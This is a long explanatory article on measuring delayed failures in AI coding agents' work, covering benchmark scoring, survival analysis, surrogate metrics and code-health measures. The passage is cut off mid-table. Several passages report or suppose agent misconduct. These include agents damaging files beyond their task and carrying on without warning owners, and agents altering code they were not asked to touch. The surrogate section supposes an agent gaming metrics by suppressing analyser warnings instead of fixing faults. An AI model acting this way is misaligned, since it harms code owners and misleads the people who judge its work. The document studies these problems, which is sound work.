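# Measuring Delayed Failures in the Work of AI Agents

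## What an end-of-task score leaves out

A delayed failure is a problem that an AI agent's work causes but that appears only after the work has been scored. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit them and run commands, and that carries out a task in many small steps with little human help. Most research on delayed failures concerns coding agents, which change programs. Software projects keep a dated record of every change, so a researcher can go back months later and see what became of an agent's change. Few researchers do this, and the usual practice is to score the work once, on the day the agent finishes.

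### How a coding agent gets its score

An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the scoring. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and defines the outcome as the state of the environment when the trial ends. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. This is a sensible guard against agents that merely claim success, but it leaves out anything that happens to the reservation after the trial ends.

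The scoring rule for code grew out of how developers already work. To change a shared project, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before merging it. The project also has a test suite, a set of small programs that each run part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark in *SWE-bench* from pull requests and test suites. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the human fix, and has to write its own fix.

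OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a hand-checked subset of 500 tasks, sets out the scoring rule most clearly. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, show whether the agent solved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix, show whether the agent broke something that worked. An episode counts as a success only if every test in both sets passes. The tests are hidden from the agent while it works.

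Individual benchmarks have become less useful, but the rule of scoring work by whether it passes tests has lasted. *SWE-bench Verified* stopped being a useful measure because, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, scores had come to reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks but uses the same rule. Pass rates on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, still defines success as passing tests, above all the fail-to-pass ones.

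The rule is only as good as the tests behind it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were defective, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Many of the defects lowered agents' scores because the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Other defects raised scores by letting incomplete fixes pass, and the engineers who reviewed the tasks judged that such thin testing was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

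The score can also miss damage to existing behaviour. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 additional tests per task for existing behaviour, but *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the grader runs only the test files that the human fix modified. An agent can therefore break a distant part of the project and still get full marks, even if the project already has a good test for that part.

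### A missing constant in librealsense

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026), a study of AI-written changes in public repositories, describes a small case that shows what happens after a task is scored. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, edited a Python script that tests camera frame rates in librealsense, Intel's software for its RealSense cameras. The edit was meant to replace bare numbers with named constants, so that a reader can tell what each number is for. One line made the script pause for some seconds while the device started. Copilot replaced the number in that line with the name `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC` but never gave that name a value.

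Python looks up a name only when it executes the line containing it, so the script loads normally and crashes only when a run reaches the pause. A little over three weeks later, a maintainer added the missing definition, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC = 3`, with a commit message that mentions the project's weekly automated test run.

Nobody scored this change as a benchmark episode, but at delivery it would probably have been scored as a success with no regressions. A tidying job repairs nothing, so there would be no fail-to-pass test, and the score would depend entirely on the pass-to-pass tests. The project's other tests would presumably still have passed, since a faulty test script does not alter the library. Only a grader that ran this script, probably with a camera attached, would have hit the crash.

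The result of a later check would have depended on what it counted and on its horizon, meaning how long after delivery the observation continues. After one week, a count of follow-up fixes (later changes that correct a fault from an earlier merged change) would have been zero, but a fresh run of the script would have crashed. After two months, the count would have been one, with the fix's date and human author recorded.

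This failure was minor, because the fault was in a test script and the repair took one line. It was also avoidable. Static analysis, the automatic inspection of source code without running it, easily catches undefined names, and Liu and colleagues used it to find more than 23,000 undefined-name warnings in AI-written changes. Whether a failure counts as delayed depends partly on which checks someone ran on the first day.

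### Four kinds of delayed failure

The librealsense fault was a latent defect, a fault present at delivery that no check has yet exposed. A latent defect is revealed when someone runs the faulty code, which may happen in a scheduled test or when a customer uses the software. In firecrawl, a popular web-scraping tool, the coding agent Devin added a call that used a variable not defined anywhere in the function. Any program that executed that call crashed, and the fix took 42 days. A defect like this affects users first, and then a maintainer has to trace the crash back to a change that somebody else requested.

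A regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. An old test can reveal one, and so can a user who relied on the old behaviour, so regressions often harm people who had no interest in the new feature. In *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code, the model Kimi deleted an interface that the explainshell program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone. Kimi's test passed, but a test file that had passed before the cleanup now failed. All seven models in the benchmark caused regressions, in 115 runs altogether. The *RepoClean* grader detects these regressions immediately because it reruns the old test files. If it had skipped those files, the same mistakes would have become delayed failures.

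Regressions and latent defects overlap. A regression that no test covers is also a latent defect until someone encounters it, so a study that counts both has to avoid counting it twice.

In other cases the code works and keeps working but is very hard to change. This problem shows up in a follow-on task, a later change that someone requests to the delivered work. The change takes extra hours, or adds computing costs if another agent makes it. If nobody requests a change, the problem does no harm. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) argues that the upkeep falls particularly on a project's experienced developers.

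Deferred side effects are not part of how the code behaves. In one task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, the agent had to finish a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab, a code-hosting service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned the full main score of 1.0. A separate safety scan of the 11 uploaded files found that the code still contained an access key that the benchmark's designers had planted. If the key had been real, the harm to the account's owner would have come only after a stranger found and used it.

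*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes reports of file damage by agents. In 42% of the reports, the agent harmed system files, personal files or secrets outside the project. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so it gave the owner no warning. These percentages cover only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote up, so they don't show how often such failures occur per episode. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measures rates under test conditions. In 21.5% of coding cases in its worst set-up, agents altered surrounding code that they should have left alone, and the end-of-task score did not register the fault.

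### Three times that are easy to confuse

A fault enters the code at one time, first does harm at another, and is noticed at a third, so the length of a delay depends on which two of these times it runs between. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, defines the relevant terms. A fault is the cause of an error, and stays dormant until something activates it. An error is the wrong internal state that results, and a failure occurs when the service a user receives goes wrong. Some errors never reach a user, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it, so a fault may have a date of entry but no date of first harm.

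In librealsense, the first date is when Copilot's commit introduced the undefined name. The second is when a run first reached that name, which the published account does not give. The third, when someone noticed the failure, falls somewhere between that run and the repair. The "three weeks" in the story is therefore the time from introduction to repair, which is the easiest interval to find in a project's history but is longer than the time it took anyone to notice.

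Years can pass between the introduction of a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and its discovery. Google's Syzbot continuously feeds the kernel random inputs to find crashes. *SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, 2024) rebuilt old versions of both the kernel and the search tool for 559 bugs to find the earliest day Syzbot could have caught each one. On average, a bug existed for 331 days before Syzbot could have found it, and Syzbot then took about 74 more days to do so. One fault in the handling of USB devices dated from February 2015. Syzbot reported it two days after a developer added a warning in May 2021 that made the fault visible.

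Neither interval shows when a bug first harmed anyone. Bursey and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to exploit a bug throughout the years when Syzbot cannot find it. The bugs also come from ordinary kernel development, so the averages can't be used to forecast results for agents' code. Still, in agents' code too, time to discovery depends on both the fault and how well people look for it. A project with thorough tests may therefore look worse in its first month than a project that nobody tests. Some faults will also remain undiscovered when a study ends, which statisticians call censoring.

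### Technical debt and maintainability

Technical debt is extra future work caused by a choice that met the immediate need. Cunningham (1992) introduced the comparison with borrowing in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on building financial software. Immature code, Cunningham wrote, "may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer". The interest on the debt is the time developers later spend coping with code that is not quite right. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) gives a definition agreed on by a group of researchers, built around the cost of future changes, and concludes that debt matters only if someone plans to change the system. Ugly code doesn't matter, for example, in a script that nobody will open again.

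A passing test run gives little information about technical debt, because the tests check only what the program does today. Suppose that two agents fix the same rounding error. One corrects the shared function, while the other pastes a corrected formula into the five places where the error showed. Both fixes give the same answers and pass the same tests. When the rounding rule changes next year, the first version needs one edit. The second needs five, and whoever makes them has to know about all five places.

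Maintainability is how easily whoever works on the code next can understand, correct and extend it. The standard ISO/IEC 25010, as quoted by arc42, a reference site on software quality, ties it to the "intended maintainers" and can be read as describing either a property of the product or something the maintainers experience. On the second reading, the same file can be maintainable for the team that wrote it but not for a newcomer. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that even code with little technical debt is a serious problem if the team does not understand it. This seems to be a real concern when an agent wrote the code. A test run involves no maintainers, so it cannot measure what they understand.

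Maintainers can find problems that tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 pull requests by AI agents, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had already merged, so METR adjusted its results for their strictness. After this adjustment, they would still have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing work. Some of it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not properly solve the issue.

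The agents had no chance to revise after feedback, as a human contributor normally would, and the newest model in the sample dates from 2025, so the proportion may well be different now. The study also could not show whether patches rejected for poor quality would have caused problems later. A maintainer who rejects such a patch is predicting that it would, but these merge decisions were hypothetical.

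### Evidence from after the episode

Several kinds of evidence bear on what happens later, and they answer different questions.

- Code metrics, mostly from static analysis, can show on the first day whether delivered code has features that tend to precede trouble.
- Chained benchmarks make an agent keep building on its own code, and so test whether its early choices spoil its later work.
- Paired experiments set the same follow-on task on agent code and on human code. They can isolate whether the agent's version is harder to build on.
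- Trials with human developers measure whether people who inherit the code lose time or make more mistakes.
- Tracking of merged code shows how long faults last in real projects and how often someone has to write a follow-up fix.
- Adoption studies compare projects or companies before and after they take up AI tools, which is the way to ask whether upkeep changes for the organisation as a whole.
- Incident reports and surveys from running systems reveal which harms occur at all, including those outside the code, though seldom how often.

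## Statistics of outcomes that arrive late

Any study of delayed failures ends with some cases that have not failed yet, and its result depends on how the researcher treats them. Medical researchers and engineers have long had the same problem when a study ends with patients still alive or machines still running. They handle it with survival analysis, and most of its methods also apply to code.

Let T be the time from a change's delivery to its failure, with T infinite if the change never fails. The goal is to estimate P(T ≤ h), the probability that a change fails within the horizon h.

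The researcher also has to choose which event counts as the failure. Many studies use the date of the first follow-up fix, because project histories record these fixes. T is then the time until the repair, which was three weeks in the librealsense case.

### Why "no failure yet" is not a success

Suppose a project merged a change ten days ago and nobody has had to fix it since. We know only that the time to failure, T, is greater than 10 days. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, because the failure date, if there is one, lies to the right of the last observation on a timeline. A researcher who records the change as "no failure within 90 days" is guessing about the remaining 80 days.

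A simple count of failures comes out too low, because changes that look clean today may still fail, while those that have already failed stay counted as failures. The error is largest for the newest changes. If a company compares an agent it adopted last month with one it adopted last year, the newer agent will look better simply because its code has had less time to fail.

Take 100 merged changes, of which a researcher has watched 60 for 90 days and 40 for only 30 days.

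| Changes | Failed by day 30 | Still watched after day 30 | Failed between days 31 and 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 watched for 90 days | 6 | 54 | 9 |
| 40 watched for 30 days | 4 | 0 | unknown |

The simple count gives 19 failures among 100 changes, or 19%. This assumes that the 36 changes that survived their 30 days also survived the next 60.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator avoids the guess by splitting the time into intervals and using, in each interval, only the changes that somebody was still watching. All 100 changes count for the first 30 days, and 90 of them survive, a share of 0.90. Only 54 changes count for days 31 to 90, and 45 of them survive, or about 0.83. A change must survive both intervals to reach day 90, so the estimated survival is 0.90 × 45/54 = 0.75, and the estimate of P(T ≤ 90) is 25%. The estimator assumes that the 36 unwatched changes fail at the same rate as the 54 watched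 ones, which adds 6 failures to the 19 observed.

In general the estimator multiplies one such factor for every date on which something fails:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all failure dates up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of failures on that date, and nᵢ is the number of changes still under observation just before it. The two-step version gives the same answer in the example because no observation ends partway through a stretch.

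The far end of a Kaplan-Meier curve needs careful interpretation because few cases remain there and each one moves the curve a lot. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) plots such curves for how long merged lines of code stay unmodified, and two of the late drops each came from a single pull request.

### The Cox model and the hazard ratio

Kaplan-Meier curves describe one group at a time. To compare agent code with human code while allowing for other differences, such as the size of a change, researchers usually turn to the Cox model. It works with the hazard λ(t), the rate at which failures occur at age t among changes that have not failed before. The model assumes that

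λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × exp(βx)

where x is 1 for an agent's change and 0 for a human's. The baseline λ₀(t) is the hazard for human changes, and it may rise and fall with age in any way. The hazard ratio is exp(β), so a ratio of 2 means that at every age, surviving agent changes fail at twice the rate of surviving human ones.

The Cox model is popular because it can estimate β without knowing the baseline. For each failure, it calculates the probability that this particular change would be the one to fail, out of all those still at risk. Suppose 30 agent changes and 70 human changes remain at some age. With a hazard ratio of 2, the probability that the next failure comes from an agent change is (30 × 2) / (30 × 2 + 70), or 46%. The baseline multiplies every term in this fraction, so it cancels. The fitting procedure picks the β that makes the actual sequence of failures most probable. A stratified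 version gives each repository its own baseline, so it doesn't compare agent code in a quiet project with human code in a busy one.

A hazard ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If 25% of human changes fail within 90 days, a hazard ratio of 2 implies that about 44% of agent changes fail in that time (1 − 0.75²), rather than 50%. The two ratios are nearly equal when failures are rare.

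The ratio may also change over time. Rahman and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.83 for the modification of agent lines, but a test rejected the assumption that it was constant. The ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 after that, so the single figure of 0.83 is an average that depends on how long the study ran. As an alternative, they report the restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of days a line stays unmodified within a fixed period. Over the first 90 days, agent lines lasted 0.8 days longer than human lines, a difference well within the noise.

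### Deleted code, abandoned projects and quiet bugs

Sometimes a maintainer deletes or rewrites code before its defect shows. Statisticians call this a competing event because it makes the failure impossible. With censoring, the failure may still happen but go unobserved.

Suppose that 10 of 100 changes fail in the first 30 days, maintainers then delete another 30, and 12 of the remaining 60 fail by day 90. If the researcher treats the deletions as censoring, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 1 − 0.90 × 48/60, or 28%, although only 22 changes failed. The 22% figure is right for a maintainer who wants to know how many failures to expect. The 28% figure estimates how many changes would have failed if nobody had deleted any, assuming the deleted code was no worse than the rest. It probably was worse in many projects, since people tend to delete code they dislike. But if a study reports only the 22%,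 an agent whose work maintainers often delete will appear to cause few failures. It seems best to report deletions as a separate outcome alongside failures.

Abandoned projects are harder to handle. When developers leave a project, bug reports and fixes stop, but the repository stays online and looks free of faults. A researcher can end the observation at the last sign of activity, so the later months don't count as evidence of health. But the Kaplan-Meier estimator and the Cox model assume that the end of observation is unrelated to how likely the code was to fail. If the developers left because the code had become unmanageable, the censoring is informative, meaning the lost cases differ from the ones that remain.

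The data alone can't show how large the resulting error is, but they can bound it. In the original example, 36 changes are not observed after day 30. If none failed by day 90, the true figure is 19%, and if all did, it is 55%. The estimate of 25% depends on the assumption that these changes resemble the others.

Even a calendar deadline can violate this assumption. The newest cases have always been observed for the shortest time, and they may come from a newer agent or a different mix of tasks. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) makes the same point about online experiments. The customers whose outcomes are already known joined first, and they can represent the rest only if neither the mix of customers nor their behaviour has changed.

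If a recorded signal explains which cases go missing, a researcher can model the chance that an outcome is observed and correct for it. In a simulation by Chen where this chance depended on an early signal, analyzing only the observed cases understated the effect by 4.7% to 8.5%. An estimator with a correct model of the missing cases came within 1.6% of the true effect. Researchers cannot make this correction if nobody recorded why cases went missing, which is common when volunteers lose interest in a project.

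Comparisons are distorted when users find faults faster in some projects than in others, even when nobody deletes or abandons anything. For example, 20% of the changes in each of two libraries might contain a fault. If users of the popular library find 10% of the remaining faults each week and users of the obscure one find 1%, then after 13 weeks about 15% of the popular library's changes will have a known fault, compared with about 2.5% of the obscure library's, even though the code is equally good.

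Comparing changes within the same repository helps, but agents and people may work on different parts of it. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, 36% of the lines from supervised assistants such as GitHub Copilot were in test files, compared with 24% of the human lines. It is better to check both groups equally closely, for instance by running the same new tests on all changes when they reach the same age, but researchers who only read project histories cannot do this.

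### Waiting the same time for every case

The simplest remedy for censoring is a fixed window. The researcher picks a horizon, counts failures within it, and drops every case observed for less time than that. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) used this method with a 30-day window for follow-up fixes to merged pull requests. The resulting percentage is easy to understand and requires no model of delays.

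The fixed window wastes data, however. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could use only 4,505 of 6,774 agent pull requests, and the smallest group, from Claude Code, lost 67 of its 130. The method also leaves out what was observed in the dropped cases. Suppose 8 of the 40 briefly watched changes in the example had failed by day 30, instead of 4. A 90-day window would still give 15 out of 60, or 25%, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate would rise to 28%.

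Something similar may have happened in the real data. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison period, the fixed window gives a fix rate of 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for humans. Their Kaplan-Meier curves, which include the newer merges, reach 4.5% and 2.6% by day 30. If new and old merges needed fixes at the same rate, the two methods should differ only by chance, so the gap suggests that the newer agent merges needed more fixes.

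The length of the window should depend on how long defects take to be discovered. Researchers in defect prediction, who train models to flag risky changes as developers submit them, call this delay verification latency. In practice, a model can learn only from changes whose outcomes are already known, so a study that trains on labels that were not yet available at the time of the prediction will overstate how well the model would work.

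*Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, measured the time from a faulty change to its repair in ten open-source projects with 6 to 14 years of history. The delay ranged from one day to 4,210 days, or about eleven and a half years. The median was 15 days in Brackets, a code editor, and 416.5 days in Spring Integration, a Java framework. A 30-day window would therefore catch most of the known defects in Brackets but miss most of those in Spring Integration. The true delays must be longer, because these figures include only defects found by the time the data were collected.

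Cabral and colleagues propose labeling a change "defective" as soon as somebody traces a defect to it, and "clean" if nobody has done so after 90 days. If a defect turns up later, the label changes and the model learns from the corrected case. In eight of the ten projects, the median delay was below or fairly close to 90 days, so roughly half or more of the defective changes had the right label by then, and the rest were first labeled clean. The 90-day wait is a compromise. A longer wait would make more labels correct, but the model would be learning from older changes, which may no longer resemble new ones as the project and its developers change.

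### Modelling the delay

A researcher can estimate how likely a case that has not yet failed is to fail later, instead of waiting to find out. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) developed this approach for online advertisements, where a purchase may come up to a month after a person sees an ad. The method fits two models together, one to predict whether a purchase will ever happen and another to predict how long it will take. A case with no purchase counts as a negative only if more time has passed than the predicted delay.

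For code, let p be the probability that a change ever fails, and s(e) the probability that an eventual failure takes longer than e days. A change can be silent at age e because it will never fail, which has probability 1 − p, or because its failure is still to come, which has probability p × s(e). The probability that a silent change will still fail is therefore

p × s(e) / (1 − p + p × s(e))

Suppose a quarter of changes eventually fail, and the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. A change that has not failed after 30 days still has a 17% chance of failing later. After 180 days, the chance is below 2%. The fitting procedure alternates between computing these probabilities and re-estimating the delays and p, the share of changes that eventually fail. When re-estimating, it counts each change that has not yet failed as a fraction of a failure, equal to its probability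 of failing later.

The method depends heavily on how the delays are distributed. Chapelle assumed an exponential distribution, which means that a failure still to come has the same chance of arriving the next day, however much time has already passed. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, object that real delays are often periodic and differ from case to case. Their model learns the distribution from the data, and it predicted purchases better than the exponential version on a real dataset. Delays in software are probably periodic too, since a weekly test run tends to expose faults on the same day of the week.

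Flexibility does not help with failures that take longer to appear than the longest observation in the record. If that observation lasts six months, a change that will fail after two years looks the same as one that will never fail. Advertisers can see nearly every purchase by waiting a month or two, but a researcher facing the delays that Cabral and colleagues found would have to wait for years.

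### Surrogates

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of an outcome that takes too long to observe. For example, static analysis warnings on the day of delivery could serve as a surrogate for follow-up fixes over the next two years. Correlation with the later outcome is not enough to make a measurement a good surrogate. Regulators once approved heart drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, wrongly expecting the drugs to prevent deaths.

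Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a stricter standard. Let x be the treatment and S(t) the history of the surrogate up to time t. The criterion is that

λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

so that, for anyone who knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the forecast. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome. In the software example, an agent's change and a human's change with the same warnings would need to have the same rate of later fixes. The criterion fails if agents also cause trouble that static analysis does not detect, such as a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

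A measurement can meet this criterion for one comparison and fail it for another. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood-pressure drugs but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. By the same reasoning, a metric that works for comparing two human teams may not work for comparing a human team with an agent.

Several early measurements together are more likely to meet the criterion than one alone. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them using two datasets. The first is older and contains both the early measurements and the long-term outcome, so the researcher can use it to learn how to predict the outcome from the measurements. The second comes from the new experiment and contains the treatment and the early measurements, but not yet the long-term outcome. The surrogate index is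 the predicted long-term outcome for each case in the experiment, and the difference in the average index between the groups is the estimated effect of the treatment on that outcome.

Suppose that, in a linear model fitted to old projects, each extra warning is associated with a 2-percentage-point higher chance of a fix within two years, and each failed build in the first week with a 10-point higher chance. If an agent's changes average 0.5 more warnings and 0.1 more failed builds than human changes, the predicted effect on the chance of a fix is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

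Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, using nine years of employment records. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its first six quarters, using a relationship learned at three other sites. The estimates came close to the true long-run effects, and their standard errors were 35% smaller than those of estimates based on the full nine years. They were more precise because they left out variation in the later years that was unrelated to the programme.

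The method needs three assumptions. Assignment to treatment must be as good as random, given what the researcher knows about each case. The surrogates must satisfy Prentice's criterion. The early measurements must also predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. All three are in doubt for agent code, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent and the long records come mostly from human code. Athey and colleagues also point out that researchers cannot test Prentice's criterion with data of this kind, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome.

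In *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, Kallus and Mao (2020) think that such strong conditions "almost always fail in practice". They use surrogates only to add precision to an estimate based on some real outcomes. Chen recommends a related method, prediction-powered inference. It estimates the effect among cases whose outcome is known, then adds the predicted effect in the whole sample minus the predicted effect in those cases. Errors in the predictions tend to cancel because they affect both predicted effects.

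In Chen's test on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, a bad surrogate index was off by 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A check for disagreement between the surrogate index and prediction-powered inference raised an alarm in only 11% of the trials, so an analyst would usually have had no warning. Prediction-powered inference requires the known outcomes to be a random sample, and it was less reliable when outcomes were rare. In a sample of 30,000 users with few purchases, its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time. Both limits apply to delayed failures, because they are also rare and the first outcomes to arrive come from the oldest cases, not a random sample.

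### When developers optimise for the surrogate

A surrogate that once predicted failures well can stop doing so after developers train agents to score well on it. Suppose that changes with static-analysis warnings fail 30% of the time, changes without warnings fail 10% of the time, and half of an agent's changes have warnings. The agent's failure rate is then 20%. Its developers start rewarding it for producing fewer warnings, and the share of changes with warnings falls to 10%. The surrogate index now predicts a failure rate of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%, even if the actual rate is still 20%.

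The accuracy of this prediction depends on how the agent removed the warnings. If it fixed the underlying faults, the prediction may be about right. But it could also have learned to add comments that switch the warnings off, or to rewrite a faulty line so that the analyser no longer detects the pattern. The failure rate would then stay at 20%. If the changes that still have warnings fail as often as before, those without warnings must now fail about 19% of the time, nearly double the old rate. The old data don't show this effect because nobody wrote that code to avoid the analyser's warnings.

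In Prentice's terms, the training can change the surrogate without changing the outcome. The same can happen with an end-of-task score. Passing hidden tests is a surrogate for lasting quality, and developers have optimised for it more than for any other measure of code. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping the surrogate out of training, but labs also tune their agents indirectly, for instance by choosing the version with the best benchmark results. Checking the surrogate against real outcomes for each new agent is more reliable.

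### The price of rare events

Real outcomes are expensive because failures are rare. The figures from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 2.34% for human changes and 3.68% for agent changes, give a realistic example. The usual formula for the number of changes in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a study of two equally good groups would show a significant difference only one time in twenty. The value 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, at 80%. With these rates, n is about 2,550 per group, or 5,100 changes in all, of which roughly 150 would be failures. The actual study had 2,012 agent changes and 4,063 human ones, which gives almost the same power.

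Detecting smaller differences or rarer failures requires a much larger sample. To detect half the difference, 2.34% against 3.01%, a study needs about 9,100 changes per group. For serious failures that occur in 0.1% of human changes and 0.157% of agent changes, the same relative difference as before, it needs about 62,000 per group.

The formula also assumes that the changes are independent, but changes in the same repository rarely are, because they share tests, reviewers and users. If a comparison between different repositories takes ten changes per group from each repository, and the correlation within a repository is 0.05, the required sample rises by 45%, to about 3,700 changes per group. Comparing agent and human changes within the same repository can offset some of this increase, because the shared conditions then affect both groups.

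### Models that retire before their labels mature

Collecting a large sample and waiting out a long horizon can take so long that the model may be out of use before the study ends. A company that merges 200 changes a month from one agent needs almost 13 months to collect 2,550. With a 90-day horizon, the last labels arrive after about 16 months. If the company switches models halfway through, the sample mixes two agents. Starting again after each switch would avoid this, but the study may never finish.

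Published studies have the same difficulty. Rahman and colleagues followed pull requests merged up to the summer of 2025 until the end of that year. They published their findings in 2026 and warn that these may not apply to agents released after August 2025.

A study with a shorter horizon gives results sooner, but it measures only early failures. The hazard ratios from Rahman and colleagues show no difference between agent-written and human-written lines in the first two weeks but a clear difference after three months, which a two-week study would have missed. The later difference could be partly due to when the code was written, because most of the agent code in that dataset was newer than the human code.

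Researchers could instead use old models to learn which early signals predict late failures, then apply those signals to new models. Athey and colleagues suggest a similar approach for social programmes, using a "library" of surrogates that researchers have checked in several studies. For agents, each entry would depend on the new model failing in the same ways as the old one, which is least certain when the new model is much more capable. After a month or so, researchers could compare the forecast with the fastest failures, but the forecast of slower failures would remain untested.

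Late results about a retired model are still useful because its code stays in the project. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that most follow-up fixes to an agent's merged work came from the same agent, and they ask what will happen to that code once the model is gone. A maintainer who inherits the code needs to know how often it will fail in its third year, even if nobody can run the model any more.

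## Code metrics as early warnings

A code metric is a number that a tool computes from source code, usually without running it. Metrics can be computed on the day the code is delivered, so they are natural candidates for surrogates, but few studies of agents' code have tested whether metrics predict later trouble.

### What the metrics count

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has one path, and each `if` or loop adds another, so a function with three `if` statements has a complexity of 4. More paths mean more cases to test, and developers expect functions with high values to contain more defects.

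Cognitive complexity is meant to measure how hard code is to read. It adds a point for each break in the control flow and further points for nesting. Three `if` statements in a row score 3. Three nested `if` statements score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because a reader at the innermost line has to keep all three conditions in mind. Cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases. The later harm here is the time the next maintainer spends working out what the code does.

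Duplication is the share of lines that repeat other lines, exactly or in structure. If a maintainer later changes the repeated code but misses a copy, that copy becomes a latent defect, as with the rounding formula pasted into five places.

Static-analysis warnings come from rules that match suspicious patterns. SonarQube, a widely used analyser, divides them mainly into bugs, security problems and "code smells", which are patterns that tend to make code hard to maintain. A bug warning about a call with the wrong number of arguments exposes a latent defect, because the call will crash when it runs. A smell warning, such as one about an overcomplicated function, only predicts that future work on the code will be harder.

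Composite scores merge many measures into one number. CodeHealth, from the Swedish company CodeScene, scores each file from 1 to 10 and counts 9 or more as healthy. CodeScene's *How is Code Health Calculated?* lists more than 25 factors behind the score and links them to maintenance costs and defects. *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents*, by the company's principal researcher, Borg, cites studies in which healthy code had on average 15 times fewer defects and developers added features to it twice as fast. CodeScene sells the tools that compute the score, and its employees co-wrote those studies. The figures are also associations, and a company's unhealthiest files are probably often its oldest and busiest, which would have more defects even if they were tidy.

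### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether an agent's code gets worse as the agent builds on it, which a single snapshot can't show. The revised version has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, up from 20 problems and 93 checkpoints in the first version. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent reads a specification and writes a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it receives new requirements and its own earlier program, but no record of the earlier conversation.

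In one problem, the agent builds a code-search tool. The first version searches only Python files, for exact text or simple text patterns. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python into every part of its first version will have to rewrite the tool at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth, which it could avoid by building a general interface for adding languages.

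The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, and the agent decides how to organise the code. The agent never sees the tests, because they could hint at a good design. The tests cover core behaviour, error handling, less obvious cases and everything that earlier checkpoints required. A strict pass requires passing all of them, an isolated pass leaves out the tests from earlier checkpoints, and a core pass requires only the core tests.

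Orlanski and colleagues also compute two metrics at every checkpoint. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It should rise when an agent handles each new requirement by adding another branch to the same function. Each function f has a mass

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is the cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of source lines. The square root keeps length from dominating. Erosion is then

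erosion = (total mass of functions with CC > 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 100 | 16 × 10 = 160 |
| B | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| C | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

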